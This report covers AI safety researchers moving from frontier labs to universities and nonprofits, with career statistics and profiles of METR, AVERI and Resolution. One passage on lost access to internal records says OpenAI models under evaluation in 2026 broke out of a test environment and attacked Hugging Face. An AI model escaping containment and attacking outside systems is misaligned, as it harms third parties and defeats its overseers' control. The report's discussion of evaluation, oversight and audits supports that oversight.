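# Safety researchers who leave frontier AI labs for universities and nonprofits

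## Frontier labs, their safety researchers and the ways out

A frontier lab is a company that trains the most capable general AI models. The best known are OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind. All three employ safety researchers, who work to find, measure or reduce harm from AI models. Some later leave for a university or a nonprofit, bringing first-hand knowledge of lab work that few outsiders have.

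### What safety researchers do

Alignment research tries to make AI systems, including ones that do not exist yet, act in line with human goals and values. OpenAI's stated mission is to develop artificial general intelligence (AGI), which it defines as autonomous systems that can do most economically valuable work. Since its founding, it has employed people to keep such systems from causing a catastrophe. Goldman (2024), in *Exodus at OpenAI*, pointed out that AGI safety researchers also developed some of the most effective ways of stopping present models from writing malware or explaining how to make bioweapons.

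Evaluation means measuring what a model can do and how it behaves. OpenAI set up a Preparedness team in 2023 to test its most advanced models for catastrophic risks, including cyberattacks, biological threats and models acting on their own. OpenAI uses the results in its safety framework, a lab's published rules on which tests and protections its models need as they become more capable. In September 2026 OpenAI rated Astra, a model in development, "Critical" for cyber capability, its first use of that level. According to Infobae's *El exjefe de seguridad de OpenAI volvió a la empresa* (2026), the rating meant Astra, with the right tools and access, could find unknown flaws in many well-protected systems and work out how to exploit them without a person guiding each step. OpenAI delayed parts of the model's development and release while it strengthened its protections.

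Safeguards work is closer to the product and its users. At OpenAI, Andrea Vallone led research on how a model should respond to users who show signs of emotional dependence or mental distress, according to The Decoder's *OpenAI safety researcher joins Anthropic's alignment team*. Policy staff deal with rules and disclosure. David Robinson, for example, led the writing of the safety reports OpenAI publishes with each major launch.

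One job can span several of these areas. Johannes Heidecke, OpenAI's head of safety systems until July 2026, covered both alignment and the testing of dangerous capabilities. People in the field also disagree about the main danger. Some ask only whether a model does what it is supposed to do, while others worry about a system that deceives its overseers or resists shutdown.

### What the labs have that outsiders lack

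The founders of Resolution, an alignment research nonprofit, considered joining a lab instead and said it would have given them access to models, security, and a view of training as it happens. They expect some of the strongest models to stay out of general circulation for long periods after development. A lab may then refuse to share such a model with an outside group that has not invested heavily in security, or may be unable to because the decision is not the lab's alone.

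The founders stayed outside the labs anyway. They argue that if their research finds only obstacles, they can say so more loudly from outside, and they think safety research in the labs has narrowed to too few approaches. They were recruiting and raising money when they wrote this, so their view of the labs' research is partly an argument for their own research. Their list of what they gave up is easier to trust because it goes against their interest in attracting staff and funding.

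Resolution also falls short of frontier labs on computing power and pay. It has a $160 million grant from Coefficient Giving, of which $52 million depends on how hiring goes and how much computing it needs. The grant can pay for small and medium-sized experiments but not large training runs. Salaries are well above what universities and nonprofits usually offer, but Resolution tells applicants that it will not match the equity (company shares) that frontier labs give their staff.

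Researchers who leave also lose access to internal records, which employees can use to look into an incident without waiting for an announcement. After leaving, they have only what they remember and are free to repeat. In 2026, OpenAI models under evaluation broke out of a test environment and attacked Hugging Face, a company whose online repository much of the open-source AI world relies on. TNW's *OpenAI split up the team that assessed catastrophic model risks* (2026) noted that what regulators and reporters know about the episode comes from OpenAI's disclosure at a security conference.

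### Outward moves and the three routes

An outward move is a move from a frontier lab to a university or a nonprofit. People reach those destinations by three routes.

A professor may take leave to work at a lab and then return to their university. David Duvenaud of the University of Toronto worked at Anthropic from June 2023 to October 2024, a period the university describes as an extended sabbatical. By his own account, he led a team of five that built evaluations to meet commitments in Anthropic's safety framework. Someone like Duvenaud, who held a university or nonprofit post before joining the lab, is a returner.

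Other researchers start nonprofits. Rishub Jain, formerly of Google, helped to start Sampura Research, which plans to build a "judge" for AI models, a system that checks their behaviour and calls in a human when its AI component is unsure. According to NDTV Profit's *Ex-Googlers Are Planning AI-Human Hybrid To Prevent Rogue Models*, Sampura had raised $6.5 million and had pledges for another $4.2 million. Some of these nonprofits are evaluation organisations, which test the labs' models or examine their safety claims from outside.

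The remaining route is through government. Geoffrey Irving worked at OpenAI and DeepMind, became chief scientist of the UK's AI Security Institute, and then co-founded Resolution. Researchers who take this route may reach a nonprofit several years after leaving a lab, and some of what they know will come from their government work.

Much of the movement out of the labs does not fit the definition. Moves between rival labs do not count, such as Vallone's from OpenAI to Anthropic, or Dylan Scandinaro's from Anthropic to OpenAI in February 2026 to run its Preparedness team. Moves to commercial start-ups do not count either, even where safety is the company's stated purpose. Ilya Sutskever, OpenAI's former chief scientist, founded Safe Superintelligence in June 2024 with safe superintelligence as its only product, and the company has reportedly raised $8 billion. Singh (2026), in *What are AI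 neolabs and why are they betting on safe superintelligence?*, cited a count of 29 new research companies that together raised $23 billion over two years. The sums available to nonprofits are small by comparison.

Some researchers leave the field altogether. Tech Brew (2026) reported that Mrinank Sharma, who headed safeguards research at Anthropic, resigned in February 2026 and planned to study poetry.

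### Departures since 2021

The first large departure produced another frontier lab, with its own models and secrets. In early 2021 eleven OpenAI employees left to start Anthropic, according to the blog post *How the company that created modern AI accidentally created its biggest competitors* (2025). Scripps News' *AI safety shake-up* attributes their departure to concerns about governance.

In 2024 OpenAI lost much of its long-term safety staff. Daniel Kokotajlo, a governance researcher, quit in April. Sutskever and Jan Leike, who led the "superalignment" team, resigned in May. The team had looked for ways to control AI more capable than all humans combined, and OpenAI dissolved it after they left. Leike wrote that safety had taken a back seat to "shiny products" (Goldman and Kahn, 2024, *Top OpenAI researcher resigns, saying company prioritized ‘shiny products’ over AI safety*).

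That August, Kokotajlo told Goldman that about 16 of the roughly 30 people who had worked on AGI safety at OpenAI remained, meaning nearly half had left. He did not think they had acted together: "I think it's just people sort of individually giving up." His figure is an approximation, made four months after he had left, and it depends on whom he counted as working on AGI safety. Some of those who stayed had moved to other teams where they could do similar work. OpenAI's reply, which Goldman printed, defended the company's safety record but gave no count of its own. Kokotajlo's estimate is best read as a sign of a large loss in a small group. It covers only departures, so it doesn't show how many of those who left went to universities or nonprofits.

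Miles Brundage, who had led a team on policies to help OpenAI and society prepare for advanced AI, did plan to found or join a policy nonprofit. Meyer (2024), in *OpenAI suffers departure of yet another AI safety expert*, reported his exit in October 2024. Brundage cited limits on what he could publish at the company. Kokotajlo had made a similar complaint in August, describing a "chilling effect" on staff who tried to publish research on the risks of AGI.

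Researchers left all three labs in 2026 and gave widely different reasons. In February, the month Sharma resigned, the research scientist Zoë Hitzig left OpenAI over its plans for advertising in ChatGPT. Alex Turner resigned from Google DeepMind in July after objecting to Google's defence agreements. Jacob Coxon, who had spent three years at OpenAI and Anthropic, resigned from Anthropic in September. Broadband Breakfast's *Anthropic Researcher Resigns With Warning About the Dangers of AI Development* (2026) reported his accusation that both companies cared more about beating their competitors than about safety.

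OpenAI reorganised its safety teams as researchers left. Platformer's *OpenAI disbanded its mission alignment team* revealed that the company had broken up that team early in the year and moved its seven members to other teams. Heidecke left in July, when OpenAI merged its safety and research teams under one vice president. Stan (2026), in *OpenAI folds safety into research as head of safety exits*, called this the second such change in less than two years. The Financial Times then reported that OpenAI had disbanded the Preparedness team at the end of July. OpenAI denies this, but it and the newspaper agree that separate senior staff are now responsible for areas such as biological and cyber risk.

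Robinson resigned in October, after three and a half years at OpenAI. He had helped draft its safety framework and overseen the safety reports for 12 model launches. In an essay for The Atlantic, "I Quit OpenAI Because Its Culture Is Broken", he criticised the company's habit of releasing systems and strengthening the safeguards when problems emerge. He wanted protections more like those of nuclear power and aviation, and new science before anyone builds significantly more capable models. Mint's *‘No place to grow artificial minds’* quotes his remark that he was joining "a parade of former colleagues". OpenAI replied that it pauses training or holds models back when it needs to slow down. The company dismissed three other safety researchers the same month in a separate dispute. The Indian Express' *OpenAI safety employee quits, says ‘time for trial and error is over’* names no next employer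 for Robinson, so his resignation cannot yet be counted as a move to a university or nonprofit.

A researcher who leaves a lab can also return to it. Aleksander Madry, the first head of OpenAI's Preparedness team, left the company in May 2026 to work on making AI more useful to people. He returned in October, saying that the safety problems of more capable AI had to become a central priority. He had seemed likely to go back to MIT, where Infobae reports he is still on leave from his professorship.

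Many of the researchers who left joined other labs. Leike is now at Anthropic, where Vallone reports to him. In *Why We Opted Not to Work at the AI Labs*, Frazier (2026) suggests that universities lose more people to the labs than the few who return make up for, and warns that the labs are drawing away the professors and students whose expertise society needs to govern AI.

### Two questions about the moves

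A shared research topic is weak evidence that people who make outward moves carry lab methods and habits with them, because labs publish papers and anyone can use the ideas in them. A specific practice, such as a way of checking whether a model is hiding an ability, would be better evidence, provided that the lab used it before the move and the new organisation adopted it afterwards. The evidence is strongest when the practice would have been hard to copy from published work. Much of what lab alumni (former employees of a frontier lab) know may be tacit knowledge, which people learn by doing and papers do not fully record. Resolution gives the example of judging which theorems to prove and which experiments to run, a skill that researchers learn through long experience and close mentoring.

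The question is harder to answer for researchers who return to academia. Duvenaud was an established machine-learning researcher before he went to Anthropic, so a method he uses in Toronto today may be one he brought to the lab. Comparing groups like his with similar groups that hired no lab alumni would help settle such cases. The direct evidence on safety researchers consists mostly of individual histories, but there are measured comparisons for other scientists and engineers who changed employers.

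The moves may also keep lab staff and outsiders talking. Kokotajlo mentioned in 2024 that he still had friends working on AGI safety at OpenAI. Such friendships may matter a good deal, but private conversations leave little record. Papers that alumni write with former colleagues after the move are firmer evidence, and so is permission to use a lab's models or internal systems beyond what the public gets. The strongest evidence would be a lab changing its practice because of something a former employee found after leaving. Economists who study job moves use the term "reverse knowledge flow" for knowledge that reaches a former employer through someone who has left.

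Contact can have other causes, though. OpenAI gave $7.5 million to The Alignment Project, a fund for independent research. *Advancing independent research on AI alignment* attributes the gift to OpenAI's belief that no single organisation can ensure that AGI is safe. A team at the UK's AI Security Institute ran the fund, and Irving, who had worked at OpenAI, was the institute's chief scientist. His history with the company may or may not have helped the fund get the grant. To show that a researcher's move out of a lab led to this kind of contact, one would need evidence that the contact began with the move, or that comparable outside groups without lab alumni do not get it.

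## Moves back to universities

Frazier suggests that few people return from the labs to universities. This is hard to check for safety researchers, because the large studies of AI careers do not separate them from other AI researchers. The studies focus on people leaving universities, but they still give a rough idea of how common it is to return and what people give up when they do.

### Traffic in both directions

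The most detailed figures are for the United States. *Attention (And Money) Is All You Need* (Akcigit, Chikis and colleagues, 2026) matches people who had published papers to US employment records. It follows the jobs and pay of 42,000 AI researchers between 2001 and 2021, including those who had stopped publishing. It counts someone as an AI researcher if the field they had published in most was one of seven, including machine learning and computer vision.

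In 2001, 48% of the AI researchers in the sample worked in industry, and by 2019 the share was 68%. Over the same period, the number matched to university jobs rose from about 3,800 to about 12,000, while the number in industry grew from 3,500 to 22,500. The change in shares therefore reflects where new researchers took jobs as well as how many people left universities.

The share of university AI researchers who moved to industry each year rose from 2.2% to 3.4% through the 2010s and into the early 2020s. Among those under 40, it reached 6.6% in 2021. After 2017, young researchers' moves to firms with at least 1,000 employees and 20 years of history increased, while their moves to other firms stayed flat. OpenAI, founded in 2015, was too young to be in the first group, so the increase mostly concerns companies like Google and Microsoft.

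Pay helps explain why researchers tend to move from universities to industry. The top 1% of AI researchers in industry earned about $1.94 million a year in 2021, against $392,000 for the top 1% in universities (both in 2015 dollars). Twenty years earlier the figures were $595,000 and $301,000. The industry figure is probably too low, because the records leave out unexercised stock options. Researchers who moved to industry also ended up earning 63% more than comparable researchers who moved between universities. Among scientists of all kinds the premium was 23%. The study did not measure the pay cut that people take when they return, but a safety researcher who leaves a lab for a professorship presumably gives up a similar amount, and much more if they are among the highest paid.

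Akcigit and colleagues do not report how many people moved from industry to a university. They do report that about 70% of the researchers who left universities remained in industry within five years, so at most about 30% went back. An annual departure rate of 3.4% among 12,000 university researchers is about 400 people, so a 30% return rate would mean that roughly 120 of them went back.

Even as a ceiling, the 30% figure is weak evidence about professors who join a frontier lab. Many of the people who leave universities are young, and the university group includes doctoral students, whose positions were going to end anyway. The 30% covers both students who take a company job and become professors four years later and professors who return to their university after a sabbatical. The data count every employer that is not a university or similar college as industry, even nonprofits, so a researcher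 who leaves OpenAI for a research nonprofit has not changed sector. The records also end in 2021, before the release of ChatGPT and almost all the departures of safety researchers described above.

The study's best-known result is that researchers who move to industry publish 65% fewer papers a year. The team compared researchers who left a university for industry with those who moved between universities, reasoning that both groups were willing to change jobs. The first group published about 2.1 papers a year before the move, so a 65% fall would bring them to around 0.7. They were also 30 percentage points less likely to publish anything in a given year. Their patents rose more than sixfold, but from only 0.06 a year.

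The comparison covers only researchers who left universities between 2004 and 2018, after four years there, and then spent four years outside them. Duvenaud's 16 months at Anthropic would have been too short to count. Press coverage tends to omit these conditions. *Intelligenza artificiale* (De Agostini, 2026), which summarizes an article in The Atlantic, gives the 65% figure as the drop for people who leave academia for industry. The piece is about professors whom the labs hired in the past few months, some of whom are on leave and may return within a year or two. How much they will publish in the meantime is unknown, but it could be less than the figure implies because labs have become more secretive since 2018.

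In *The Privatization of AI Research(-ers)*, Jurowetzki, Hain and colleagues (2021) used publication records to count moves in both directions between universities and companies. They found a net flow towards industry, but also that a "non-trivial number" of researchers moved into academia. They did not separate people returning to academia from people who had started out in a company, so the result shows that researchers do move from companies to universities, but not how many of them are returning. They also excluded anyone whose publications they could observe for less than five years, which removes many young researchers, and safety research at the labs is a young field.

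Jurowetzki and Hain returned to the subject with new colleagues in *The private sector is hoarding AI researchers* (2025). Using OpenAlex, an open database of scholarly work, they found that young, highly cited scholars at leading institutions were the most likely to leave for industry. After the move, these scholars' research tended to become less novel and less influential. The study focuses on departures, and its main findings do not include the rate at which researchers return to universities.

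Schneier on Security's *Academia and the “AI Brain Drain”* cites a model based on nearly seven million papers. It compares top-cited researchers some five years into their careers with people who have ten years' experience and average citations, and it puts the younger stars' chance of leaving for a company within the next year 100 times higher. The two groups differ in both career length and reputation, so the figure does not measure the effect of reputation alone. It does suggest that many of the researchers companies most want have no permanent university post to return to and would have to compete for one.

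Safety researchers may not follow these patterns. AI safety is not among the seven fields that Akcigit and colleagues used. An alignment researcher who publishes mainly in machine learning would be in their sample but not identifiable as a safety researcher, and a policy researcher such as Brundage might not be in it. Safety researchers may also care more than others about being free to publish or to criticise a company, which would make them more willing to accept lower pay. The 2024 departures from OpenAI fit that idea, but many of those who left went to other companies.

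### Why publication records miss returners

Publication-based studies infer where people work from the affiliations on their papers. A professor who joins a lab is recorded as having moved only if a paper lists the lab as their affiliation. Otherwise, the professor disappears from the data or, after returning, appears never to have left. Akcigit and colleagues note that researchers who leave publish so much less that they drop out of the record just when their careers become most interesting.

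An example with invented numbers shows how large the error can be. Suppose 100 professors leave for AI labs. After two years, 30 return and the other 70 stay for good. Of the 30 who return, 10 published something under the lab's name. The other 20 have fewer publications from those two years, but their publication lists show no other sign of the move. The 70 who stayed had more time to publish under the lab's name, and 35 of them did so at least once.

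| | What happened | What the papers show |
|---|---|---|
| Professors who left for a lab | 100 | 45 |
| Professors who came back | 30 | 10 |
| Share who came back | 30% | 22% |

Someone working only from papers would find a third of the returners and calculate a return rate of 22% instead of 30%. The calculated rate could also be too high. If the labs had let only 20 of the 70 long-term staff publish, the papers would show 30 departures and 10 returns, a rate of 33%. The number of returners is too low in both cases, but the error in the rate depends on which people the labs allow to publish.

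A paper can take a year or more to appear, so work that a professor did at a lab may be published under the lab's name after the professor has returned to the university. A researcher who works at both may list only the university, so the paper shows no sign of a move.

Safety researchers could be easier to trace than most researchers. According to De Agostini, the work that labs still publish tends to be about safety rather than the capabilities of their most advanced models. But Brundage and Kokotajlo both complained of limits on publishing at OpenAI, and much safety work ends up in internal reports or in release documents with long lists of contributors.

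Payroll records solve the main problem because they include people who don't publish. In the invented example, they would include all 100 departures and all 30 returns if every job was in the United States. They would not include a professor at the University of Toronto, or a consultant, because US companies report consulting fees on different tax forms. For a group this small, a list made by hand from CVs and university announcements would probably be better.

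### The terms on which professors go

A professor who takes a leave of absence stops teaching for an agreed period, usually without university pay, and keeps the post. A sabbatical is a break from teaching that universities grant after some years of service, often on full or partial salary. The distinction can be unclear when a lab is involved, as with Duvenaud's "extended sabbatical". Professors on either arrangement have a job to go back to, so they can leave the lab, or disagree with it while there, more easily than a colleague whose whole income depends on the company.

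In a joint post, a professor works for a university and a company at the same time. Such posts were once common in AI. According to Fortune's *AI companies court AI PhDs with huge pay packages* (2025), in the years before ChatGPT many top corporate labs, including OpenAI and Google DeepMind, let established academics keep their university appointments at least part-time. These academics could keep teaching and training graduate students while doing research for the company.

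Akcigit and colleagues partly measured how common such joint posts are. Among AI researchers whose main job was at a university, 9.9% also held a job outside one in 2001 to 2016, and 11.5% did in 2017 to 2021. The share hardly changed among researchers in all fields. The figures include any second job with an outside employer, not just posts at AI labs, but exclude consulting. They can also omit the best-paid joint posts, because the team treated each person's highest-paid job as their main one. A professor who earned more from a lab than from the university would count as working in industry.

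The idea of a move back applies less well to people who hold joint posts, since they never quite left the university. Gillian Hadfield, a legal scholar and economist, advised OpenAI on policy from 2018 to 2023 while she was a professor at the University of Toronto, so her students did not lose their supervisor. If she took ideas from the company to her classes, or from her classes to the company, it would have happened gradually, and researchers would have no single date for a before-and-after comparison.

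Other people join a lab straight from a doctorate and become professors later, so they leave for a university but are not returners. They have less security than a professor on sabbatical, who can publish nothing for two years and still have a job to go back to. To get a first faculty job, they have to persuade a hiring committee, and committees rely heavily on published work. If lab staff publish as little as the general figures suggest, each extra year at the lab makes a faculty job harder to get, unless the lab's name makes up for the missing papers.

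Labs hired professors rapidly in 2026. The Atlantic identified more than 80 current and former professors at Anthropic, OpenAI, Meta and Google DeepMind, De Agostini reports, and observers think the true number is higher. The count includes people who have given up their posts, not just professors on leave, and it is not limited to safety researchers. Anthropic's recent recruits included an economist from Stanford, a theoretical physicist from Maryland, a philosopher from the University of Texas at Austin and the head of electrical engineering and computer science at Berkeley.

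Several academics who recently joined AI companies are on leave from their universities and could return. Jewish World Review's *AI poaching*, a reprint of a Washington Post article, reports that Aaron Chatterji, OpenAI's chief economist, is on leave from Duke University. The economist Anton Korinek and the mathematician Jacob Tsimerman are also on leave from their universities. Rahul Jain of the University of Southern California joined Google DeepMind in March on an academic leave. Sanmi Koyejo of Stanford went to Meta in July, and at the time it was unclear whether he would keep teaching or go on full leave.

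These last two cases come from 张's *美国顶尖教授批量离校加入OpenAI、Anthropic等AI巨头*, a Chinese summary of reporting by The Information. In the same article, Joey Gonzalez, a computer scientist at Berkeley, says that ideally academics would go into industry, learn things they could not learn on campus, and bring them back to their students. He doubts that this cycle will continue. He expects most of his colleagues who went to AI labs on sabbatical to stay, because it would be very hard to give up a lab's computing resources and go back to working with graduate students who have hardly any.

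Gonzalez knows the people concerned, so his opinion is useful, but it is a forecast from one department. It can't be tested yet, because a professor who joined a lab in July 2026 has been there for only five months, and someone halfway through a leave has not yet decided whether to return. If a large share of this group does return to universities, it will happen in 2027 and 2028. The 70% figure from the payroll records is consistent with his forecast, although it covers an earlier period and mostly other kinds of people.

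### Professors who returned, and one who did not

Duvenaud is the clearest case of a safety researcher who went to a frontier lab and then returned to a university. Before Anthropic, he was known for work on the mathematics of neural networks, particularly a kind of network whose calculation is a continuous process instead of a series of separate layers. At Anthropic, his team tested individual models for specific dangerous abilities or behaviour.

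Back in Toronto, he turned to whether people could lose control of their future without any AI system seizing power. *Gradual Disempowerment*, which he published with five co-authors in January 2025, argues that this could happen through economics, culture and politics. Economies and governments serve human interests partly because they need human workers, taxpayers and soldiers. If AI gradually replaces people in those roles, that need weakens, and so does people's influence. A model could pass every test in a lab's safety framework and still contribute to that loss of influence.

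Duvenaud worked on evaluations at Anthropic for more than a year, but the best-known work from his first months back at a university was not an evaluation. His case is therefore poor evidence that researchers who return bring lab methods with them. It fits better with the idea that universities give people room to study questions that labs don't need to answer before a release. Even that is uncertain, since he might have become interested in the subject of that work without working at Anthropic.

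Scott Aaronson's history is easier to interpret because he had not been a safety researcher before he joined OpenAI. He is a quantum computing theorist at the University of Texas at Austin. In June 2022 he announced on his blog that he was taking a year's leave to work on the theory of AI safety at OpenAI, and he stayed for two years. His main project there was a text watermark that uses a secret key to steer a model's choices among likely next words, in a way that readers do not notice but anyone with the key can detect.

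Aaronson's research turned to AI alignment when he joined OpenAI, and he has continued that work alongside quantum computing since returning to Austin in 2024. His case is reasonable evidence that a stay at a lab can bring a new subject into a university department. It is weaker evidence that a stay can bring in lab methods, because his watermarking work drew on the kind of mathematics he already knew.

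Pavel Izmailov moved back to a university to take his first faculty job. He finished a doctorate at New York University in 2023 and joined OpenAI, where he worked on an experiment with the superalignment team. The team trained a strong model on answers from a weaker one to see whether the strong model would outperform it. The weaker model stood in for humans, who will one day have to oversee systems more capable than themselves. Izmailov later worked at Anthropic, and he became an assistant professor at New York University in 2025. He had spent little time as an independent researcher before joining the labs, so they probably shaped his idea of how to run a project more than they shaped Duvenaud's. He is just starting to build a research group, and it will be some years before anyone can tell from his students' work whether he passed on any of that approach.

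Madry, by contrast, has not returned to MIT. His research there was on making neural networks robust, so that small, deliberate changes to an image or other input would not cause errors. This was good preparation for running OpenAI's Preparedness team, which he joined in 2023. When he left OpenAI in May 2026, he could have returned to his professorship, but he chose a new venture and then rejoined OpenAI in October. He has now been on leave from MIT for about three years.

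## Founding research nonprofits and evaluation organisations

Duvenaud, Aaronson and Izmailov left the labs for university jobs that were already funded, but a researcher who leaves to start a nonprofit has to create the job. That takes a research aim the labs neglect, a funder, a few colleagues, and a legal entity that can accept donations and sign contracts. An organisation that studies the most advanced models also needs the labs' permission to use them and an agreement with the labs on what it may publish.

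Founders do not always take these steps in the same order. METR, the best-known evaluation organisation, began as a team inside another nonprofit and later became a separate legal entity. Resolution announced its plans before it had the money for them.

### From OpenAI to ARC and METR

Paul Christiano, who led work on aligning language models at OpenAI, left in early 2021 and founded the Alignment Research Center (ARC), a nonprofit in Berkeley, the same year. ARC began with theory, using mainly mathematics and thought experiments to look for a training method that would make a model report what it knows even when people cannot check the answer. This work needed little computing power and no access to a lab's unreleased models, so a small group could start on it at once. The foundation Open Philanthropy, now called Coefficient Giving, recommended about $1.5 million in grants to ARC in 2022.

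ARC then began a very different project, testing what the labs' newest models could do. Xataka's *Qué es y quién está detrás de METR* reports that ARC hired Beth Barnes to run it, and that she and Christiano had overlapped at OpenAI. According to METR's *Beth Barnes*, she had already checked OpenAI's code-writing models for misalignment before their release and helped the company develop safety targets. She had also worked with DeepMind's chief scientist on forecasting how AI models improve as they grow.

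Her team, ARC Evals, started in 2022. According to METR's *Updates*, the team announced in September 2023 that it would leave ARC, and in December it became a separate nonprofit named METR, short for Model Evaluation and Threat Research. ARC continued to work on theory. This two-stage start explains why Business Standard's *What is METR, the US-based nonprofit evaluating frontier AI systems?* dates the organisation to 2022, while The Star's *How do you measure an AI boom?* (2026) dates it to 2023.

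In April 2024, Emma Abele became METR's executive director and Barnes moved to head of research. Barnes is now chief executive, with Chris Painter as president.

METR is small, with about 30 people in April 2026, when The Star described its chart of the length of tasks AI agents can complete as an obsession among researchers and investors. Business Standard later reported around 35. METR's website lists 25 technical and seven operations staff besides its leaders and policy team, so the total is now probably a little higher. Some staff came from labs more recently than Barnes did. Xataka names Joe Benton, who had just arrived from Anthropic, and Josh Engels, formerly of DeepMind.

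Donations provide nearly all of METR's income. Its first large grant came in October 2024 through the Audacious Project, a funding initiative housed at TED. In August 2026 METR announced that it had raised commitments of about $71 million in six months. Its other supporters include the Packard Foundation, the Pew Charitable Trusts, Schmidt Sciences and the UK's AI Security Institute. A small part of its income comes from a contract to advise the European AI Office on how to assess the risk of losing control of AI.

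METR accepts no money from AI companies, but it acknowledges that they give it "significant free tokens". Tokens are the units in which labs measure and charge for use of their models. METR uses the free tokens for research and engineering as well as evaluations.

METR's rule on individual donors has become stricter. In 2025, Barnes wrote in *ElizabethBarnes's Quick takes* that METR was open to donations from lab employees, as long as they were not senior decision-makers and their gifts made up less than half of its funding. METR's *Why donate?* now rules out any donation made by employees of frontier AI companies or at their direction. This probably costs METR money, because lab employees with valuable shares are among the most likely large donors to AI safety. But it also prevents staff at the companies METR evaluates from supplying nearly half of its budget, which the old rule allowed.

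### Miles Brundage and AVERI

Miles Brundage led the Policy Research and AGI Readiness teams at OpenAI, according to IFP's *Miles Brundage*. He left the company in October 2024, co-founded the AI Verification and Evaluation Research Institute (AVERI) in 2025 and launched it publicly on 15 January 2026. In an interview for Kahn's *Former OpenAI policy chief creates nonprofit institute, calls for independent safety audits* (2026), he said he had learned at OpenAI that labs "kind of write their own rules", because nobody forces them to work with outside experts.

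AVERI wants every frontier lab to undergo outside audits. In *The Launch of AVERI*, Brundage defines an audit as one in which a third party rigorously checks a developer's safety and security claims and evaluates its systems and practices against relevant standards. The auditor must have deep and secure access to non-public information. Auditors might go beyond testing a model and check whether the lab ran its own tests properly or followed its safety framework during training.

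At the launch, Brundage and more than 30 co-authors published a paper proposing four "AI Assurance Levels". Level 1 covers some outside testing with limited access, which is roughly what labs already allow. Level 4 would provide enough assurance for countries to rely on in an AI safety treaty.

AVERI plans to work out what a good audit requires and build tools for it, while Brundage expects accounting firms, testing companies and start-ups to perform most of the audits. AVERI also plans some pilot audits with companies to show that the idea is practical. It does not plan to become an auditing business, which would give it a financial interest in how strict the standards were, though Brundage does not make this point explicitly. His model for the longer term is the Public Company Accounting Oversight Board, a US nonprofit that inspects the auditors of companies' accounts. It was set up after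 the accounting scandals of the early 2000s, including the one at Enron.

However, AVERI can succeed only if other people act. Brundage told Kahn that pressure for audits could come from businesses that buy AI models, insurers, investors or governments. Some has come from governments. In September 2026 California's governor signed one law that sets standards for "independent verification organizations" and another that creates a registry of AI evaluators, as Jefferson Public Radio's *‘Evaluators’ are supposed to keep AI from killing us all. No pressure* (2026) reported. These laws move in the direction AVERI wants, but many groups were calling for outside evaluation by then, and AVERI's part in the change is unclear.

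At its launch, AVERI had raised $7.5 million of a $13 million goal, which would fund 14 staff for two years. The goal works out at about $460,000 per staff member per year, with all other costs included. The $7.5 million would have paid for the full team for about 14 months, but AVERI started with only seven people, including Brundage. The money came from foundations, individuals and an AI insurance company, among others, and no donor gave more than half. AVERI accepts free use of models, which several labs offered, but takes no cash from frontier model developers, according to TBPN Digest's *Miles Brundage launches AVERI, an independent AI auditing institute* (2026).

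Duvenaud and Hadfield, the Toronto professors with past roles at Anthropic and OpenAI, advise AVERI. A new nonprofit can therefore draw on lab experience without hiring the people who have it.

### Geoffrey Irving and Resolution

At OpenAI and DeepMind, Irving helped establish reinforcement learning from human feedback, which trains a model using people's judgements of its answers. He also led the teams that built DeepMind's first large language models. He left DeepMind for the UK AI Security Institute (AISI) in December 2023 and started there in April 2024 as a research director, later becoming chief scientist.

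Irving recalls in *Reflections on AISI* that he thought of his move to AISI as giving up technical safety research to advise on policy. He had assumed that most of the research he cared about belonged inside a lab, but he changed his mind at AISI. At first he spent about 80% of his advisory time there on safety cases, which are structured arguments that a system is safe enough to use. By the end he spent about 20% on alignment and the rest across most of the institute's research teams. He left to move back to the San Francisco Bay Area for family reasons and remains an adviser to the institute.

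His new nonprofit launched in June 2026 as Sequent. Clark (2026) described it in *Import AI 461* as a merger of people from AISI's alignment team and from Timaeus, an alignment research group. Timaeus applies singular learning theory, a branch of mathematics about models in which many different internal settings produce the same behaviour. Daniel Murfet, its head of research, had given up a tenured post in pure mathematics to work on this. Three of Sequent's seven founders came from AISI and four from Timaeus.

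Two weeks later the founders changed the name to Resolution, after discovering that a start-up called Sequent had launched about a month before them. That start-up works on formal verification (mathematical proof that software behaves as intended). *Geoffrey Irving's Shortform* explained that a friend and former colleague had founded it. Resolution opened its first hiring round at the same time as the name change.

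Resolution aims to have the equivalent of 40 to 80 full-time staff two years after its launch, and its initial fundraising goal was $100 million to $150 million. Both numbers are large for a group focused mainly on theory. Much of the planned spending is on AI models that would do part of the research. The founders thought this had become realistic because coding agents had improved rapidly since late 2025 and AI models had begun to solve open problems in mathematics, but they were not confident that automated research would succeed in time to make superintelligence safe.

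No single approach seems likely to work to them either, so they want to pursue several at once. Resolution will have separate research divisions, each under a director with substantial freedom over its research, culture and hiring. The directors report to Irving. The founders listed five possible areas:

- scalable oversight, which looks for ways to supervise AI systems that are more capable than their supervisors
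- learning theory, which studies how training shapes what a model learns
- heuristic arguments, which are a way of estimating a model's behaviour, including rare behaviour, from its internal workings
- game theory
- the "personas", or characters, that a model can adopt

The first divisions will cover only some of these, depending on which directors join.

The founders' main argument for a single organisation, rather than several small nonprofits pursuing the same ideas, is speed. If groups in different organisations compare results every six months and superintelligence is a few years away, they will have only a handful of chances to learn from each other. Researchers in one building can compare results every week. Timaeus and AISI had already found that their work fitted together, because learning theory might show when to intervene in a model's training and oversight research might show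 what the intervention should aim for. The argument is weaker for anyone who expects superintelligence to take decades. The speed of exchange would then matter less, and it would be more important to have many independent groups that do not all make the same mistake.

Resolution's $160 million grant exceeds the founders' original target, and the guaranteed $108 million alone falls within the target range. *Announcing our $160M grant from Coefficient Giving* says only six weeks passed between the first conversation and confirmation. The guaranteed part includes a small budget for grants to other alignment researchers and to shared services for the field.

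### Smaller organisations and a comparison

Founders with less money have chosen work that depends less on the labs' cooperation. Kokotajlo founded the AI Futures Project after he left OpenAI. It publishes forecasts of how AI might develop, including the widely read scenario *AI 2027*. Forecasters can use published results and interviews, so they do not need access to a lab's systems. The project shares a Berkeley workspace with METR and other AI safety groups.

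Miranda Bogen left Meta, Facebook's owner, for an established nonprofit rather than setting up her own. She had earlier worked at the nonprofit Upturn, where she co-wrote research on how Facebook's ad delivery system could produce biased results. She then led responsible AI strategy at Meta before becoming founding director of the AI Governance Lab at the Center for Democracy & Technology in Washington. Broadband Breakfast's *CDT's Miranda Bogen Presses for AI Audits That Can Change Company Behavior* (2026) calls this a path from critic to insider and back. She works mainly on civil rights and bias, so her case shows that the route is not limited to people who worry about catastrophic risk.

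The three larger organisations differ most in how much money they have and what they need from labs.

| | METR | AVERI | Resolution |
|---|---|---|---|
| Founder's work at a lab | Barnes: safety research at OpenAI, forecasting at DeepMind | Brundage: head of policy research and AGI readiness at OpenAI | Irving: alignment research at OpenAI, research leadership at DeepMind |
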